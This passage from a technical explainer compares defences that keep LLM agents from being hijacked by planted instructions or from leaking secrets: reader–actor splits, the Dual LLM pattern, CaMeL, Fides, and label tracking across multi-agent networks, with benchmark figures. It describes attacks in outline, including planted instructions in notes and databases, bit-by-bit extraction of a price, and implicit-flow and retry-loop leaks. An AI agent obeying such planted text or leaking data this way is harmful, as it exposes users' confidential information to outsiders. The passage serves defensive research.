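If ordinary software copies the completion date into the email, the agent that read the contract has no influence on the message. A reader–actor split extends this arrangement to whole tasks. The reader is an agent that can open secret data but cannot take outward actions. The actor is a second agent that can send email and fetch web pages but never sees a secret. Neither agent loses a right halfway through a task, because each starts with only the rights it will keep.

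### What the reader may tell the actor

In the notation of the revocation rule, the reader's state is secret from the start and the actor's is public. The actor can send the reader any message, because public ⊑ secret. A message from the reader to the actor is labeled secret, because the reader wrote it with secrets in its context. If the actor read that message, its own state would become secret and it would lose its right to take outward actions, unless someone lowered the message's label first. Every message the actor reads from the reader is therefore a release, even if it only reports that the reader has finished.

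The owner can limit the size of each release by having the software accept only answers from a list of k options. The limit of log₂ k bits per choice applies here too, so n answers pass at most n log₂ k bits. With eight project stages to choose from, each answer passes at most 3 bits. By contrast, a free-text message of 200 characters, using only letters and spaces, can carry 200 × log₂ 27 ≈ 951 bits, enough for seven 128-bit keys. The limit on listed answers holds even if the reader is trying to leak, as long as the software also fixes when the answers arrive.

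An actor that chooses its own questions can piece together a secret from short answers. It could ask whether the contract price is above £500,000, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Twenty answers would identify one price from about a million. An actor that has read a stranger's web page might ask those questions because of instructions on the page, so the release would not be robust as Myers and colleagues define it. The owner can prevent this by setting the questions before the actor reads anything untrusted.

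*A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (2026) describes a stricter split, in which no model reads the private records. A model sees only the approved structure of the data and helps to build the analysis, which local software then runs without calling a model. The human analyst sees the results and can still reveal them to the model's provider by quoting a figure in the next request, or by asking a follow-up that makes sense only given the last answer. The paper therefore does not claim non-interference for the whole exchange between analyst and model.

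### The Dual LLM pattern

A better-known design, proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), divides the work similarly for a different purpose. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Conventional software, called the controller, passes data between them. If the user requests a summary of the latest email, the controller stores the email as `$VAR1`, has the quarantined model summarise it, and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model receives only the names of the two variables and then tells the controller to display `$VAR2`.

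The pattern mainly keeps untrusted text away from the privileged model. That model may still read private data from a trusted source and then send messages, so it can leak secrets. In the Brown University example, the API key came from the user's own file, so a privileged model could have read and published it. A reader–actor split prevents such leaks by keeping secrets from the actor, but a planted instruction can still take over the actor, which might then send spam or delete files.

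The two goals also call for different limits on what passes between the models. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), the quarantined model can return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, since none of these can contain an instruction. The paper's shopping agent, for example, receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review instead of the review itself. These have 121 possible combinations, so they carry at most 6.9 bits. But an unrestricted whole number can encode a 128-bit key, so a type that is safe against planted instructions may still leak a secret.

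Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text undoes the protection.

### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction planted in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The planner would then send the document there without seeing the address.

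CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built to fix this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps the results of tool calls in variables, which the privileged model does not see.
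3. When the plan needs a detail from a text, such as an address, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter records where each variable's contents came from and who may read them. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might allow an email to a known address and ask the user about an unknown one.

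The design can also keep secrets from the AI company that hosts the planner, because that company receives the request but not the tool results. An owner can therefore use a large hosted model for planning and run a small quarantined model on the user's own machine.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, three times each. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Five of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies and none with them. Much of the protection came from planning in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so it could fail regardless of how the data was labelled.

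Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, even though Randori's checks were always on. One reason is that its plans can endorse untrusted data. Endorsement also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded in 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

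### Two leaks in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection, and that users have to write and maintain its policies and may tire of approving actions. Garby and colleagues found two ways in which it can also leak secrets. One of them adapts an example from the 1970s, which in outline runs as follows:

1. A program sets two public variables, `tmp` and `rich`, to true.
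2. If the secret bank balance is above a threshold, the program sets `tmp` to false, and the interpreter marks `tmp` as secret.
3. If `tmp` is true, the program sets `rich` to false.
4. If `rich` is true, the program sends an email to an outsider.

When the balance is high, `tmp` is false, so the program skips the assignment in step 3. The interpreter raises the label of `rich` only if that assignment runs, so `rich` is still public and the email goes out. When the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider can therefore tell which side of the threshold the balance is on. The strict revocation rule would block the email because it keeps one state for the whole program and raises it as soon as the program reads the balance, whichever branch follows.

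The other leak comes from a loop outside the interpreter that reruns failed programs. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. Nothing tracks the loop, so a program that adapts to each failure can extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

### Hidden variables in Fides

CaMeL's planner writes its whole program before it sees any results. The planner in Fides, the system by Costa and colleagues, chooses one action at a time and sees whatever its label allows. When a tool returns a value v with the label ℓ(v), Fides compares it with the context's label, s:

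- if ℓ(v) ⊑ s, Fides adds v to the context
- otherwise, it stores v in a variable and adds only the variable's name

In both cases s stays the same. Fides can apply this test to each field of a result separately. If a client record contains a public address and a secret credit limit, the planner sees the address, but in place of the credit limit it sees only a name such as `#limit`. The planner can pass `#limit` to a tool, and the software fills in the value after checking the policy.

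If the planner needs a variable's contents, it can open the variable. Opening a secret variable counts as exposure, so it raises s just as reading the data directly would.

The planner can often avoid this by asking a quarantined model a narrow question. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the hidden emails and answers yes or no. The planner opens only that answer, so it learns just one bit from the emails. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the meeting's details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without opening it.

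Fides records an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no from a source whose free text it would reject. When the source is secret, accepting that answer declassifies one bit. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer who sees the software accept a small value cannot tell whether the release was intended or a leak. Fides also does not hide which web pages an agent chooses to visit, and Liang and colleagues inferred private questions from those choices.

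Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1:

| Agent | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, GPT-4o, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, GPT-4o, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, GPT-4o, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Basic agent, o1, with policies | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
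| Fides, o1, with policies | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four task groups, Fides completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o when policies were enforced, and 16 more with o1. It did worse on travel tasks because the policies allow many travel tools even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding that text brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. No attack broke the policies when they were enforced. When they were off, 21 attacks succeeded against Fides because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable that contained planted instructions and acting on them.

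These scores are only indirect evidence about protecting secrets. In the tests, Fides hid data only if it was untrusted, and relied on checking recipients to protect confidential data. The tests also left out the software that forces the quarantined model to answer in a fixed format.

### Forwarding a contract unread

A manager at the building firm asks an agent to send the subcontractor's contract to the firm's auditors, who may read it, and then confirm the firm's address to the client. With a split, the task runs as follows:

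1. The actor searches for the contract. The software returns the name `#contract` but not the text.
2. The actor asks to email `#contract` to the auditors.
3. The software confirms that every recipient may read the contract, attaches the file and sends the email.
4. The actor, whose state is still public, emails the client.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents work with placeholders and that a trusted program check permissions before inserting the real data. This method doesn't use a reading agent, because nobody needs to interpret the contract.

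The client learns nothing about the contract from these steps. If the price were different, the actor would have the same context and write the same emails, and only the auditors' attachment would change. This holds only if nothing the actor sees depends on the contract's contents, including file names and error messages. For example, a file called `contract-with-late-penalty.pdf` would reveal to the actor that the contract has a late penalty.

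A strict revocation rule would block both emails if the agent had opened the contract. If the agent attached the contract without opening it, it could still write to the client, but a rule that tracks files would block the attachment to the auditors because it treats every recipient as an outsider. Separating the reading agent from the acting agent works here partly because the design also checks recipients.

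### When the next step depends on the contract

Now suppose the manager asks the agent to do whatever the contract requires this week. The contract might require the firm to notify the client, order materials, pay a deposit or do nothing. The actor cannot tell which from the name `#contract`.

If the actor opens the contract, it becomes exposed and is no better off than a single agent under a revocation rule. If the reader picks one of the four options, the actor learns at most 2 bits and can carry out the step. The actor can also write a plan in advance that covers all four cases, as CaMeL's planner would, and let the software choose the branch. The actor then learns nothing, but the action itself still leaks the secret to the client, who sees whether a notice arrives.

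Four options may not be enough, because the contract might require something that isn't on the list. A reader that could describe it in free text could also pass on anything else it had read. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and Fides when the steps are written in data that the planner may not see. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes software bugs but cannot read the bug reports, so it has to guess what is broken.

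In one of Garby and colleagues' CaMeL runs, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions, even though the planner had never read the file.

The share of tasks that depend on hidden data in this way varies with the type of work. By Costa and colleagues' count, the right tool calls depend on what the agent finds in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen face the problem at almost every click. Foerster and colleagues had a planner write out every branch before seeing the screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the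 performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

### When a split is worth having

A revocation rule is simpler to build than separate reading and acting agents, and it blocks none of the agent's work if the agent can finish its outward actions before it reads a secret. Separate agents are better when the actions have to come afterwards but don't depend on the secret's contents. For example, if the reading agent opens a salary table in the morning, the acting agent can still answer customers for the rest of the day.

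A split is also better when the actor needs a short answer that the owner is willing to release. The owner can approve in advance the release of two bits of information about the contract, which is easier than judging an email written by an agent that has read the secret data.

When the actor needs free text, the split only moves the release decision to the boundary between the two agents. If the reader writes a paragraph about the contract for the actor to send to the client, someone has to decide whether that paragraph may leave the firm. That person faces the same difficulty as the manager approving an exposed agent's email, because the reader can hide a price in its choice of words. A single boundary makes it easier to ensure that somebody checks every release, but if nobody does, the two agents leak as freely as one agent that can both read and act.

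### Labels that get lost between agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and a label can be lost at each boundary between them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The coordinator never read the details, but it pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

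Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinator puts its request in one field and the summary in another, which the receiving planner cannot read. The data keeps its labels when it is sent. They compared the designs on an extended version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack runs for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and none with separate fields.

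On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and using separate fields reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers switched off all policies about who may read what, so these experiments tested protection against planted instructions but not against leaks.

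### Label creep across a network

Even if every label survives, labels can spread until most agents in a network carry them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this label creep to find out how far the arrangement of agents can limit it. Their main experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each, in which some calls needed the results of others. They marked some calls as sensitive and divided all the calls among the agents. An agent that makes a sensitive call, or receives data from an agent with the sensitive label, takes on that label and never loses it. For each arrangement, the researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it:

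loss = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls

The networks compared were rings, stars, hierarchies, random networks and a mesh, in which every agent has a direct link to every other. Denser networks, meaning those with a larger share of the possible links, had lower losses. Across nine networks, the rank correlation between density and loss was as strong as −0.96, where −1 would mean that the denser network always had the lower loss. Sparse networks lose more because data has to pass through other agents. In a ring of five, a message from the first agent to the third goes through the second, which picks up the label although it has no use for the data. An ideal network has a direct link wherever a task needs one. With four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than this ideal, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3.

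Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent has a separate context that may stay clean. But more agents need more links, and the researchers count every link as something to monitor. Increasing a mesh from five agents to 20 raises the number of links from 10 to 190.

Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents, instead of assigning them at random, lowered the loss in every arrangement. This is the closest the study comes to testing a reader–actor split, and it supports keeping secrets with dedicated readers. The sparse networks benefited less than the ideal one because their readers still passed labelled data through other agents.

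The simulation used no language model, and its measure of loss is only a proxy for unfinished work. A calculation that runs under the sensitive label counts as a loss, although a revocation rule would allow it. The calls that introduce the label also count as losses, so when 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% in any network. The simulated agents also can't reorder a task to avoid the label, which Prudentia can do with untrusted data.

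The model also assumes that an agent reads everything it passes on. If agents forwarded hidden variables, as in Fides, the second agent in the ring would stay clean, and much of the difference between dense and sparse networks would probably disappear. But hiding data cannot help an agent that has to use the data itself. Even the ideal network had substantial losses, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a good layout will still need some form of declassification.
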